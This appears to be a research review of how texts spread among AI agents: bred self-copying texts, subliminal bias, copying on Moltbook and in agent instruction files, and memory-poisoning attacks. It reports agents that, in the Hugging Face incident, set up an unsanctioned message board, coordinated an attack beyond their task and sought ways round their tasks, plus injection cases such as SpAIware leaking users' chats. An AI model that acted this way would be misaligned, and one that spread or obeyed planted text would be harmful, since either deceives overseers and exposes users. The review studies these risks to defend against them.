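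A more capable model is not always safer, and resistance depends on the content. GPT-5.4 rejected AI supremacy in the coding project, but in the chain it accepted texts that called for an action. The comparison also favours models for which nobody had bred a text. All four authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, and the most resistant model is Anthropic's own. The transcripts are public, so outsiders can check how the judges scored them.

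An agent's situation mattered too. These are the effects on the average spread of the action texts:

| Change to the standard set-up | Effect |
|---|---|
| SOUL.md says only that the agent's "soul" is undefined | More spread |
| SOUL.md gives the agent a definite personality, such as a pirate | No reliable protection |
| Agents receive coding tasks | Less spread |
| The prompt presents the contact as part of a social network | Much less spread |
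| SOUL.md contains a paragraph warning of "mind viruses" | No spread |

Tasks limited the spread mostly by distracting agents that were already infected. In one case, an agent decided to keep the cryptocurrency file, then noticed a half-finished book-tracking program, asked the other agent about that instead and never passed the text on. A busy agent can therefore carry a text without spreading it, but may begin to spread it once the work is finished.

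The warning says that some agents carry patterns of thought that try to spread. It tells the reader to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to breed texts that could spread despite the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond one hop. In the other experiments, some agents with the warning persuaded the infected agent to clean up its SOUL.md.

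Breeding probably failed because the warning targets the clear demand to pass the text on. A text soon stops spreading without such a demand, but the demand is easy to recognise. One version of the cryptocurrency advertisement, bred against such resistance, contained a much subtler request to spread it further, but it reached a first target in only about 5% of attempts.

The written warnings in the AgentWorm experiments were much less effective, but we can't tell why from this comparison because the wording, models and attacks all differed. The perfect result in the chain covers only the texts and models that the researchers tested. They didn't test a self-copying text combined with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules), which an attacker could use.

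### A simulated social network

A text can reach more readers on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, than in a private conversation. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether a text could spread through public posts by building a local imitation called Clawstagram, which six agents filled with posts and comments. A clean agent then visited the site while the newest post contained the self-copying text. If the agent saved the text, the software wiped the agent's context, added new posts and let it visit again. The hop was complete only if the agent then wrote a post that could infect the next visitor.

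No bred text infected a second agent in this way, even when the content was harmless and SOUL.md was empty. Some agents saved the text from the first post, but they rewrote it in their own posts, influenced by the philosophical discussions on the site. For example, one post invited newcomers to a "Welcome Ritual" and listed the steps. The infected agent's version mentioned the steps only briefly in a long reflection on consciousness, which gave the next reader little reason to carry them out.

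The researchers succeeded only when they stopped relying on agents to copy the text. Their post asked visitors to install a program, which overwrote SOUL.md with the complete text. In tests limited to one hop, Gemini 3 Flash then passed the text on in about 60% of attempts, GPT-5.4 in about 5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

The imitation may have been harder to infect than the real site in one way. Agents recognised the same few names on their second visit, which may have made them less likely to post. The researchers still expect the real site to be harder to infect overall, and their search of its posts found no clear case of a text spreading through a chain of several agents.

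### Selection without a breeder

The well-copied texts succeeded mostly because the researchers selected them. Some texts also infect more targets than others along the chain, which is a different kind of selection.

| | Breeding before the experiment | Selection within the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes new versions | A model that has read the scores and conversations | Agents, when they save or retell the text |
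| What continues | The three highest-scoring texts out of nine | Every text that a judge considers likely to spread further |
| Source of the next version | The unchanged winning text | Whatever the last agent saved |
| What success demonstrates | That a text which spreads this well can exist | That agents can keep a text going, and perhaps improve it, without a breeder |

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran their four action texts for 20 hops, with 20 conversations per hop, to look for improvement within the chain. Between hops they deleted every file except SOUL.md so they could follow each change in one place. All four texts reached the last hop.

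They then measured what share of the six-word sequences in each surviving text also occurred in the original. The texts that altered saved code and deleted files hardly changed. New versions appeared but soon died out, and most survivors were identical to the original. The text that installed a program lost some of its parts and kept the rest. The cryptocurrency text split into two groups. One gradually moved away from the original, and the other no longer resembled it at all.

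The researchers then tested each surviving version in 50 new conversations. They found versions of both the cryptocurrency text and the installation text that infected more targets than the original did. Some versions credited the text to a named agent, softened an order or explained why each agent should consciously choose to continue. One line of the cryptocurrency text told readers they were free to change it.

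The last of the four questions set out earlier was whether changes can accumulate. The best evidence that they can is a version of the text that lists the agents that have carried it. Each new agent added itself to the list it had inherited, and the next agents inherited the longer list. This shows accumulation in at least one lineage, but it doesn't establish that the growing list made the text more infectious.

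The evidence for adaptation is weaker. With 50 conversations per version, two success rates near 50% must differ by about 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and by more if one picks the best of several versions. The population was also small. If about half of the 20 targets at each hop become infected, a version with no advantage can easily become common by luck within 20 hops.

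Even a real improvement could come from editing rather than selection. The agents that edited these texts were language models, which can make a request sound more trustworthy. If their edits usually improve a text, later versions would spread better without any selection among them. To check for selection, researchers could test every new version when it first appears and see whether the versions that survive are more infectious than those that disappear. They could also run a second chain in which chance decides which versions continue.

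The 20-hop runs are good evidence that agents can inherit and accumulate edits in an automatically loaded file, but only suggestive evidence that selection among agents made the texts better at spreading. The researchers describe the set-up as very artificial, and half of the texts showed no lasting change.

### A preference that no message mentions

An idea can also pass between agents without appearing in their messages. Subliminal prompting biases a model towards a concept using text with no apparent connection to that concept. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a bias spreads along a chain of six agents, all running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

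In an experiment by Weckbecker and colleagues, the first agent's system prompt says that the agent loves a certain three-digit number, and the user asks it to share this love. It writes to the second agent, which writes to the third, and so on. The number 613 makes the model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal, though nobody fully understands why. The researchers tested all thousand numbers from 000 to 999 and, for each of ten animals, chose the ten with the strongest effect.

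After the conversation, the researchers showed each agent the messages it had sent or received and asked it 200 times to name its favourite animal. They repeated this for 20 conversations per number and discarded the few in which an agent had mentioned the target animal.

With the most effective number for lions, the first agent named the lion about 1,386 times as often as the model normally does, and the sixth about 9.4 times as often. The first agent cannot have named the lion in more than 100% of its answers, so the normal rate was at most about 0.07%, and the sixth agent named the lion in less than 1% of its answers.

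Conversations about randomly chosen numbers also changed the agents' preferences, so they are a fairer baseline. On average, the first agent gave about 20 times as many lion answers with the ten lion numbers as with random numbers, and the sixth gave about twice as many. For the sixth agent, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

Weckbecker and colleagues also chose numbers that made the model more or less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. This is a small test of heredity, because the chains differ only in their starting number. The gap in accuracy between the two groups was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. The differences are statistically significant, but the gap shrank by roughly a third or more at each hop. At that rate, about 0.1 points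 would remain after three further hops.

The bias therefore passed from parent to offspring, but it faded quickly and nothing in the experiment restored it. The experiment also had no selection, and no agent had to start a new session from its files. The effect on truthfulness was small compared with that of an open instruction to behave badly, which reduced accuracy from 78.7% to 63.4%.

Weckbecker and colleagues expect networks in which most messages pass through one central agent to be especially vulnerable, because the bias weakens with distance. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) supports the idea that position matters. In its experiments with Qwen3-8B, bias had far more influence when it entered at the centre of a network than at the edge.

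The warning that stopped self-copying texts in the chain may be less useful here, because a message about a favourite number doesn't look like propaganda. But the text contains only the number, and the link between that number and lions is in a particular model's parameters. Agents running on a different model could pass the number on without coming to prefer lions. A later agent running on the original model might then pick up the preference from the number.

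## What deployed agents have been seen to copy

Researchers studying deployed agents mostly see finished texts and have to infer where each one came from, whereas in a laboratory chain they know which agent had a text first and which agent read it next. Two large public collections they can use are the posts on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and the instruction files in open-source code repositories.

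### Moltbook and its accounts

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and resembles the human forum Reddit. Accounts post in topical communities called submolts, comment on posts and vote. In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) collected about 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments from about 184,000 accounts up to the end of July.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent takes part in Moltbook. The agent installs a skill with instructions to add Moltbook to its recurring tasks. About every 30 minutes, it downloads heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follows the steps in it, such as checking the feed, commenting or writing a post.

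Observers often can't tell who or what is behind a Moltbook account. Registration takes a single server request, an email confirmation and a post on X, so one person can run many accounts. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) cite analyses suggesting that a large share of the 1.5 million accounts reported early on may have a single network origin. They also cite a finding that activity peaks during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people often trigger the posts. This finding is weaker evidence, because an agent posting on its own from an office computer would show the same pattern if its owner switched the computer off at night.

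A few accounts and campaigns also dominate the data. In the 12 days that Brach and colleagues studied, the most active accounts wrote up to about 5,000 posts each, while most wrote fewer than ten. When Papadopoulos and colleagues removed every post that mentioned the token mbc-20, the subject of a long spam campaign, their collection shrank from 1.4 million posts to 0.7 million. In the collection of Zerhoudi and colleagues, which covers nearly the same period, only 10% of posts are flagged as spam, so a study that used the flag to filter out spam would probably keep most of the campaign.

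Di Ciocco and colleagues note that researchers generally don't know which models, prompts and memory systems the agents use. The studies even differ on whether the agents have memory. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents have no memory that lasts across sessions, whereas *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists memory among the features that distinguish Moltbook from earlier platforms. OpenClaw provides memory files, but an outsider can't tell whether a given account uses them. An agent without memory could repeat a post from the day before only if it came across the post again.

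### Duplicates in the first days

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analysed 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments by 6,159 accounts from Moltbook's first 3.5 days. Holtz found copies by computing a hash of each message, a short code that is the same for identical texts. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of the messages, and seven templates accounted for 16.1%.

A long message that occurs two thousand times almost certainly has a single source. But the source could be a script, an owner's prompt or another agent's post, and the message's hash can't be used to tell which. A short, generic comment might also recur because many agents run on a model that tends to produce it.

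Two of the seven templates were versions of the same cryptocurrency advertisement, one with 2,050 copies and the other with 715. The difference might reflect selection for the first version, if agents copied the advertisement from each other, or a spammer might have run a script for longer with that version.

Holtz also looked for texts that agents had adapted. Among the messages that weren't duplicates, two messages shared on average about 4% of the words that occurred in either of them, and only 0.20% of the sampled pairs shared more than half. Holtz concludes that agents copied the templates verbatim and rarely reworded them. But this test could easily miss a family of reworded texts. If 500 of 85,000 different messages descended from one original, only about 1 in 29,000 random pairs would both come from that family.

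Text had little opportunity to pass down long chains of replies, because 93.5% of comments received no reply and the deepest thread had five levels. An agent could still copy text from one thread into another without replying to anyone.

### Outbreaks that ended with their authors

Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose bred texts spread through chains of agents in the laboratory, also looked for self-copying text on the real site. After removing the token campaign, they searched the remaining 0.7 million posts for typical phrases, such as requests to repost a message or change SOUL.md, and found about 35,000 matching posts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, by roughly 400 authors, as attempts to spread something.

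The researchers then looked for related posts by shared links or unusual names, by shared ten-word sequences, and by similarity of meaning. All three methods found essentially the same clusters. In nearly every cluster, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts, and new posts ended soon after those accounts stopped posting.

The clearest example was a request to post in a submolt called askmoltys and append the full invitation to each post. Seven accounts posted the request at regular intervals. Some other agents followed it, but the posts ended soon after the seven accounts stopped, so the text had spread at most one step from them.

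Timing can help show whether agents copied the text from one another or all took it from the original accounts. If they had copied it from one another, new copies should have kept appearing even without the original accounts. This test doesn't require knowing which model an agent runs on.

A mock religion called Crustafarianism was a partial exception. One account wrote most of the posts about it, but others kept posting for a while after the main account slowed down. The religion was also popular with people online, so some owners may have directed their agents to it. Its installation command overwrote an agent's SOUL.md, but accounts other than the main one wrote fewer than ten of the posts that included the command.

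The search would miss text that spreads without containing a request to be copied. For example, many agents might pass on a useful tip about saving memory that contains none of the phrases on the list. The search also covered only public posts, so it can't rule out copying in private messages or memory files.

### Communities that sound alike

Submolts can develop their own vocabulary, which could mean that agents learn from what they read there. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, using 377,018 posts by 46,258 accounts in 42 submolts over 18 weeks. They converted each post into a vector and measured how similar the posts in each submolt were from week to week.

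Posts became more alike in 23 of the 42 submolts, and the trend was statistically significant in 12. Posts became significantly more varied in eight others. In a random mixture of posts from all 42, similarity fell slightly, so the convergence wasn't site-wide. The vocabularies of different submolts also became less alike.

If agents were adapting to their community, those that stayed longest should have converged most. Li, Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with accounts that were active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. In none of the submolts that had converged overall did these accounts converge significantly. The change apparently came from who was posting:

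- **Arrival:** The first posts of newcomers had an average similarity of 0.47 to the submolt they joined and 0.34 to another submolt chosen at random.
- **Departure:** Accounts whose posts were typical of their submolt stayed for an average of 3.69 weeks, compared with 3.40 for the others. They also posted more often.

Posts can become more alike in this way without any copying. If ten agents whose owners want them to discuss finance leave a cybersecurity submolt, and ten whose owners want them to discuss cybersecurity join, the submolt will sound more uniform.

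However, the newcomers' first posts don't prove that they arrived with a matching style. The standard instructions tell an agent to check the feed before it posts, so it may already have picked up some wording there. Comparing long-standing accounts over many weeks wouldn't detect copying in an agent's first session. A better test would be whether a newcomer's first post is more like the posts it had just seen than like older posts on the same subject that the feed no longer displayed.

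The study found that an account's public description explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well its first post matched the submolt. The owner's prompt may explain much more, but the researchers couldn't see the prompts.

### Whether agents influence one another

Li, Li and Zhou looked for influence more directly. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with the 20 posts the agent wrote before the comment and the 20 it wrote after. If the agent had absorbed something, its later posts should have been closer in meaning to that post than its earlier ones. As a baseline, they made the same comparison using posts from that day on which the agent hadn't commented.

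On average, agents' posts became no more similar to the posts they had commented on, and the results were close to the baseline. Votes had no measurable effect either. The researchers took ten posts by an agent and checked whether its next ten were more like the most popular of them and less like the least popular. The results looked the same when the votes were shuffled at random. The researchers suggest that an agent's subject matter depends on its model or initial prompt and very little on its contact with other agents.

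This design controls for common origin better than the others. An agent normally has the same model and owner before and after a comment, so any similarity due to either should largely cancel out. The random posts help account for subjects that everyone was discussing that day.

The measure is too coarse to detect a single copied sentence, though. Suppose an agent's posts have an average similarity of 0.20 to the post it commented on. If one of its next 20 posts repeated that post word for word and the others stayed the same, the average would rise to only 0.24. If a few agents did this, the overall distribution would barely change. The result is good evidence that agents don't generally come to write like those around them, but text could still be inherited if a few agents copied particular sentences and others copied those sentences from them.

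### One instruction file for many accounts

The strongest evidence that text influences agents on Moltbook comes from the platform's own files. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to the instructions within 40 days, using 41 archived snapshots. Strict limits, such as those on how often an agent could post, changed behaviour immediately. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had no effect until the platform added it to the checklist as an explicit step. After a redesign of heartbeat.md in early March, daily posts fell by half.

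This is close to an experiment in which someone replaces the parent text, but it has no comparison group because the platform changed the instructions for everyone at once. Another event on the same day could explain a single shift, but is less likely to explain several.

Agents download heartbeat.md from the server, not from one another, so thousands of them may behave alike only because they all read the same file.

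A shared file could also explain some apparent customs. Holtz found the phrase "my human" in about 9.4% of messages and considered it a norm that had emerged on the platform. The phrase might instead come from the instructions or from the models' habits. Archived files would allow a partial check, because if the phrase was in the instructions from the start, copying between agents isn't needed to explain it.

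To test for a common origin in the model, researchers would have to run the same models with the same prompts but without access to other agents' posts. If the phrase still appeared as often, copying would not be needed to explain it. They can't do this properly without knowing which models and prompts the agents used. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that submolts had more uniform content than early Reddit communities and differed less from one another. Either shared models or repetitive spam could produce this pattern.

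### Copying between code repositories

Instruction files leave a better record than posts, because git keeps every committed version of a file, with its date and author. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2025) studied the rule files that developers write for Cursor, an AI code editor, in 401 open-source repositories. They compared lines across repositories and found that 28.7% of all lines were duplicates.

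Jiang and Nam noticed many lines that seemed to come from documents in similar projects or from public collections of templates. Instructions about the model's behaviour were duplicated more often than information about the project. This is expected, since a rule like "ask if the task is unclear" is easier to reuse in another project than a list of folders.

In October 2026, Zarzycki carried out a larger census of 22,854 popular, active repositories for *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026). Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main folder. Zarzycki treated the two files in a repository as one set of instructions because, in most repositories with both, one refers to the other. Counting them separately would have made copying between projects look more common than it was.

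| Trace in the instructions or their history | Share of instruction sets |
|---|---|
| Text typical of a command that drafts the file automatically | 15.8% |
| A block that a programming tool inserts | 1.6% |
| A paragraph identical to one in the files of at least two other owners | 3.4% |
| Nearly the same file as another owner's | 1.0% |
| First version in a commit marked as involving an AI agent | 17.7% |
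| At least one later edit | 81.8% |
| At least one later edit in a commit marked as involving an AI agent | 36.4% |

Some of the sharing comes from software. About half of the instruction sets with a shared paragraph also contain text from a drafting command or an inserted block. The other 104 show neither, and 32 of those contain the same guidelines on how coding agents should behave. Zarzycki notes that shared text may come from another project or from a common source.

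The figures of 28.7% and 3.4% don't contradict each other. Jiang and Nam counted lines, and a short line such as "Write clear commit messages" can easily appear in two projects by chance, while a whole paragraph rarely does. Zarzycki counted repositories, so a file with one shared paragraph counts as much as a file with twenty.

Zarzycki's figure probably understates copying. The census doesn't count paragraphs with only two owners, so it excludes the simplest case of inheritance, in which one project copies a paragraph from another and nobody else uses it. It also excludes paragraphs that an agent has reworded, and language models paraphrase readily.

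### Who edits the files

People and agents both edit these files, but the records rarely show who wrote a particular sentence. Of the 106,279 commits that changed the files in Zarzycki's census, 24.5% carry a coding agent's signature or name one as co-author. The share made with an agent's help is probably higher, because some tools don't add such a marker and 7.5% of the repositories with rules on commit messages forbid it. But a marker shows only that an agent took part in the commit, and a person may still have dictated the new rule word for word.

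The Cursor rule folders had an average of 1.7 authors and 5.7 commits each. People or agents had changed 281 of the 374 folders (about 75%) after creating them, with an average of 16 days between changes. Jiang and Nam didn't separate human edits from agent edits, and an agent can commit under its owner's name.

About 53% of the repositories in Zarzycki's census that have an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md have rules about the instruction files themselves, an estimate based on a language model's classification of a sample. A rule that agents should record what they learn, like the one in OpenClaw's template, would count, but the category is broader.

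Frequent editing lets changes accumulate within a project. If one commit adds a rule and the next refines it, the current file contains both changes. But each version replaces the one before it, so the versions form a single line of descent with no competing branches. Selection among files would require projects to copy a file and change their copies separately, and some of those copies to be reused more often than others.

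None of these studies measures descent between files in different projects. *Beyond the Prompt* counts duplicates, Zarzycki records traces of origin, and *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) focuses on the files' properties and themes. Zarzycki left out forks, as did Jiang and Nam. A fork is a copy of a repository that keeps the original's history up to the moment of copying, so it is one of the few cases where git records the parent. Excluding forks makes sense for studying what different projects write, but a study of inheritance could start with them.

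### Counting copies without knowing their parents

Counting copies reveals little about how a text was passed on. The 32 projects with the same guidelines might all have copied one popular page, or each might have copied the project before it, in a chain of 31 steps. A change made by the tenth project could reach the twentieth only if they copied in a chain.

Dates can narrow down where a copied text came from, but they don't settle it. Suppose the same paragraph appears in project A in March, project B in May and project C in July. If the dates are right, C can't be the source of the other two, but its paragraph could have come from A, from B or from a template that no longer exists. If B and C share a misspelling that A doesn't have, C's paragraph probably came from B, or both came from a text that already contained the mistake. With enough small differences like this, researchers could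 reconstruct a likely family tree of the copies. The method works best where software or people copy text exactly, and poorly where models correct the mistakes.

Measuring heredity by the slope of offspring on parent requires knowing which text is the parent of which. If a researcher pairs texts by similarity instead, the resemblance between "parents" and "offspring" only reflects how they were paired.

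A record of provenance would avoid this circularity. For Moltbook, the record would have to list the posts and memory entries in an agent's context when it wrote a new post, along with its model and prompt. For instruction files, a commit message could name the repository and version a paragraph came from, but a person or an agent would have to add that information.

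## Incidents in which stored text carried over

In a large incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and coordinated through messages they left for one another. Investigators had a record of which agents wrote and read particular messages. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and the agents' transcripts.

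### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI gave the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and intended each agent to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board between 8 and 13 July. The agents stored the messages as entries in the cache of an internal server for software packages. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

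In one case, PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the board, met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and posted an encoded file of its findings for the newcomer. After reading the file, the newcomer decided not to inspect some source code that its predecessor had already checked. It went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments traceable to the newcomer.

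The predecessor also told the newcomer that a scoring program would check how agents had obtained their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI used no such check, yet much of the board's work over the next days depended on this belief. Agents had also read the benchmark's published paper and could have drawn the same conclusion from it, so the repeated claim is weaker evidence of inheritance than repeated false statements often are.

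Better evidence comes from the agents' writing conventions. Too many top-level entries made the board slow to read, so on 9 July one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, 23619E, had the same idea, apparently independently, and created `zzINBOX23619E`. Its colleague 23619B wrote to this inbox and created its own, `zzINBOX23619B`.

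About eight hours after 23619E's inbox appeared, a third agent created `zzINBOX_H3BLOSC`. Seven minutes later, another agent looked at that inbox, reasoned that it would use "this new convention", and created `zzINBOX_CURR25167X`. This is the earliest clear case the investigators found of an agent copying the idea. The new inbox eventually held 124 entries.

The first two inboxes have no underscore after "INBOX" and the last two do, so each later name resembles its likely parent. But two pairs are very little evidence, and the underscore may instead be there for readability, because a name that starts with a letter is harder to tell apart from "INBOX" than one that starts with a digit.

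All these names begin with "zz", as nearly all messages on the board did. The agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages near the top. Wijk and colleagues suggest that PHASEONE10841 may have taken it from a repository called zzhacked. If so, the prefix began by chance and spread partly because agents found messages with it more easily and then used it in their own. An agent that understood the sorting order could also have chosen "zz" without copying anyone.

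On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, one agent began adding cryptographic signatures to its messages. A signature lets readers check that a message came from the holder of a given key and that nobody has changed it. By the end of the day at least 19 agents had posted keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. Wijk and colleagues report that a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first group's method, but they didn't investigate this because it happened after their study period.

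Agents therefore copied the conventions and built on some of them. The inbox names and the first signing agent's key entry both kept the older prefix and added something new. But agents designed these additions deliberately, and the investigators didn't test whether messages containing them were copied more often. Most messages were questions, answers or reports, which could influence many readers without any of them writing a new version.

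Files made up most of the board's raw entries, because agents had to split each file into many pieces. The investigators could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified. The other 23% were incomplete or corrupted, in some cases possibly because the agent stopped before sending every piece. Most files were compressed archives, which can become unreadable if a piece is missing. The files tended to arrive either intact or unusable, unlike paraphrased text, which usually loses a few details each time it is passed on.

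When the software reset an agent's workspace, the agent could lose the most recent part of its context, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent noticed messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Others posted backups of their notes on the board in case of a reset.

### Why the board came back

Agents had used a board like this before 8 July. On 12 May, according to CyberScoop, an agent in a testing environment left a note on the same kind of server asking others to upload a file it needed. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI staff, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, traced the incident's origins to 7 May.

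On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the server, which erased the messages on an earlier board. Two days later, agents in the new experiments were leaving messages again. PHASEONE10841 started the main board without knowing that another had appeared a few hours earlier. Its reasoning shows it working out that it could use the names of entries to ask other agents for help. The agents therefore probably didn't need text from the erased board to start making boards again.

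The agents shared a tendency to invent such boards, much as models that rewrite a text share habits of phrasing. OpenAI says one of the models it began training in May and June was later responsible for most of the activity in the incident. If leaving notes helped agents earn rewards during that training, the tendency could have become part of the model's parameters. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the tendency arose.

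Nearly all the agents ran on that research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This may explain why agents often understood very terse messages at once. It also makes the spread of the attack weaker evidence about persuasion. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined, although many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Most already wanted a way to pass tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so the messages mainly gave them a new way to do so.

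The agents' willingness to write is more surprising. According to Redwood Research's argument about memory, a session whose aim ends with the current task has little reason to leave notes for later ones. These agents had such aims, yet they often shared findings that no longer helped them, sometimes as their own runs were ending. They described this as helping their "peers". An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain the sharing.

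Wijk and colleagues had most of the board's messages and slightly more than 90% of its activity, but they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them and found that the model made errors. They did not calculate how many new versions each message led to, though their data would allow it, because they could identify the writer and some of the readers of many messages.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI later deactivated the research model. The plans in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* include stricter network and access controls, better alerts and monitoring of agents' reasoning. Erasing the old board had removed its text, but the agents could still start another board.

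### MemoryTrap and Claude Code

Security researchers at Cisco demonstrated how an untrusted repository could change the memory of Claude Code. A user asked Claude to set up the repository and approved installing its software packages. A script in one of the packages then overwrote the MEMORY.md file of every project on the computer. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by one of the researchers involved, calls the vulnerability MemoryTrap.

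The script wrote the text directly, so whether it was saved and how it was worded did not depend on a model. The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt. Later sessions therefore received the planted text, even in other projects and after the computer restarted.

Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a certain phrase, and Claude followed it on every prompt. In a second test, the planted text presented insecure practices as project requirements. When the user asked where to keep an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service, Claude recommended putting it in a source file that would become part of the shared repository and gave no security warning.

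The script also had a separate setting that could insert text before every prompt. If that setting was on during these tests, the results don't show how much the memory files contributed on their own.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco expects this to reduce the memories' authority considerably but gives no success rate for the attack before or after the change. Claude still reads its memory notes, and Zha and Wang found that agents in three other frameworks obeyed hostile text more often when it was outside the system prompt than when it was inside. The change may therefore help less than Cisco expects.

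Anthropic also told Cisco that it deliberately allows programs running with the user's permissions to edit settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. The update therefore changed how much authority the notes have, but these programs can still write them.

In an interview in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler says that one poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task). Cisco's disclosure demonstrates spread across sessions and projects on one computer and mentions colleagues only as a possible further risk. In that demonstration, a script made a copy of the text for each project, but none of those copies produced another.

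### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) found real companies trying to influence people's assistants, whereas Cisco's example was a demonstration. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health, law and software, and one sold security products.

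The links often sat behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts included instructions to save whole passages of advertising. If the assistant complied, it saved the text to the user's memories, where it could influence later answers.

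The prompt arrives as though the user had typed it, so an assistant that ignores instructions in web pages may still save the statement. The warnings that Pulipaka and colleagues tested might not stop this technique, because models given those warnings still saved direct requests from users.

Microsoft demonstrated the process with an invented website, whose name then appeared among an assistant's memories. But it counted prompts, not successful attacks, and doesn't report how many people clicked, how often assistants saved the statements or whether recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time.

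Microsoft says it has added protections to its assistant, Copilot, including filters for known attack patterns. It also says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It advises companies to search for links whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

The planted statements could at most persist within the assistants, because none of the prompts that Microsoft quotes includes an instruction to pass anything on. People did copy the prompts' wording from website to website. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a package called CiteMET, that let website owners add such buttons with ready-made code. Most of the resemblance between prompts may therefore come from a few shared templates. Website owners could still select among these templates by keeping the ones that seem to bring more visitors, but Microsoft's data don't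 show whether they do.

### Persistent injection in ChatGPT

*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red in September 2024, describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac computers. When a user asked ChatGPT to read a hostile web page, text on the page made ChatGPT save a memory instructing it to send the user's messages and its own replies to an attacker's server. Every new conversation loaded that memory, so the leak continued after the user had left the page.

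Rehberger reported in May 2024 that web pages could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June he sent a demonstration of the complete attack, and in September OpenAI blocked the method the app used to send data out. This fix removed the worst consequence of a planted memory, but websites could still plant one.

The original text on the web page stopped working sometime in July, and Rehberger had to find a new version. Unchanged text can therefore stop working when the software that reads it changes.

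Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes another attack on ChatGPT's memory, which starts from comments on ordinary websites. ChatGPT used a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories, to read web pages. But a comment could make SearchGPT include instructions in its answer, and ChatGPT would then follow them and save a memory. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published its advisory.

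In Tenable's attack, the text passed from one model to another before it reached the memory. Neither Rehberger's attack nor Tenable's required the saved memory to be copied to another user, so both are cases of persistence. In *ChatGPT’s memory feature supercharges prompt injection*, Nelson reports a later attack by the security company Radware that combined memory with ChatGPT's connections to email and other services. Such connections could let a saved instruction reach other people, which memory alone doesn't allow.

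### How far attackers use memory poisoning

According to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, attackers are not yet using memory poisoning widely. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said most examples came from security researchers, which gave organisations time to prepare. He predicted that poisoned text would spread between systems as agents work together more.

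Microsoft described planting recommendations as already widespread. The two views are compatible if "attackers" means criminals or spies, because Microsoft attributed all its cases to legitimate businesses. But 50 prompts are weak evidence of how common the practice is, because the amount of email traffic they came from is unknown. The count also leaves out website buttons that nobody shared by email.

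The disclosures by Cisco, Rehberger and Tenable can't fill this gap, because researchers looked for a weakness until they found one, then published the attack that worked. One success proves that a route exists in a particular version of a product, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many attempts were made and how many users were exposed. The Hugging Face incident is much better documented, but it was a single event involving mostly one model and many similar tasks.

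Attackers may also be using the technique without anyone noticing. Kasabji points out that memory poisoning need not involve malicious software or stolen passwords, which security programs normally look for. The effect may appear weeks later as a slightly biased recommendation, and a user who suspects something would have to find the saved entry and trace it to its source page or message.
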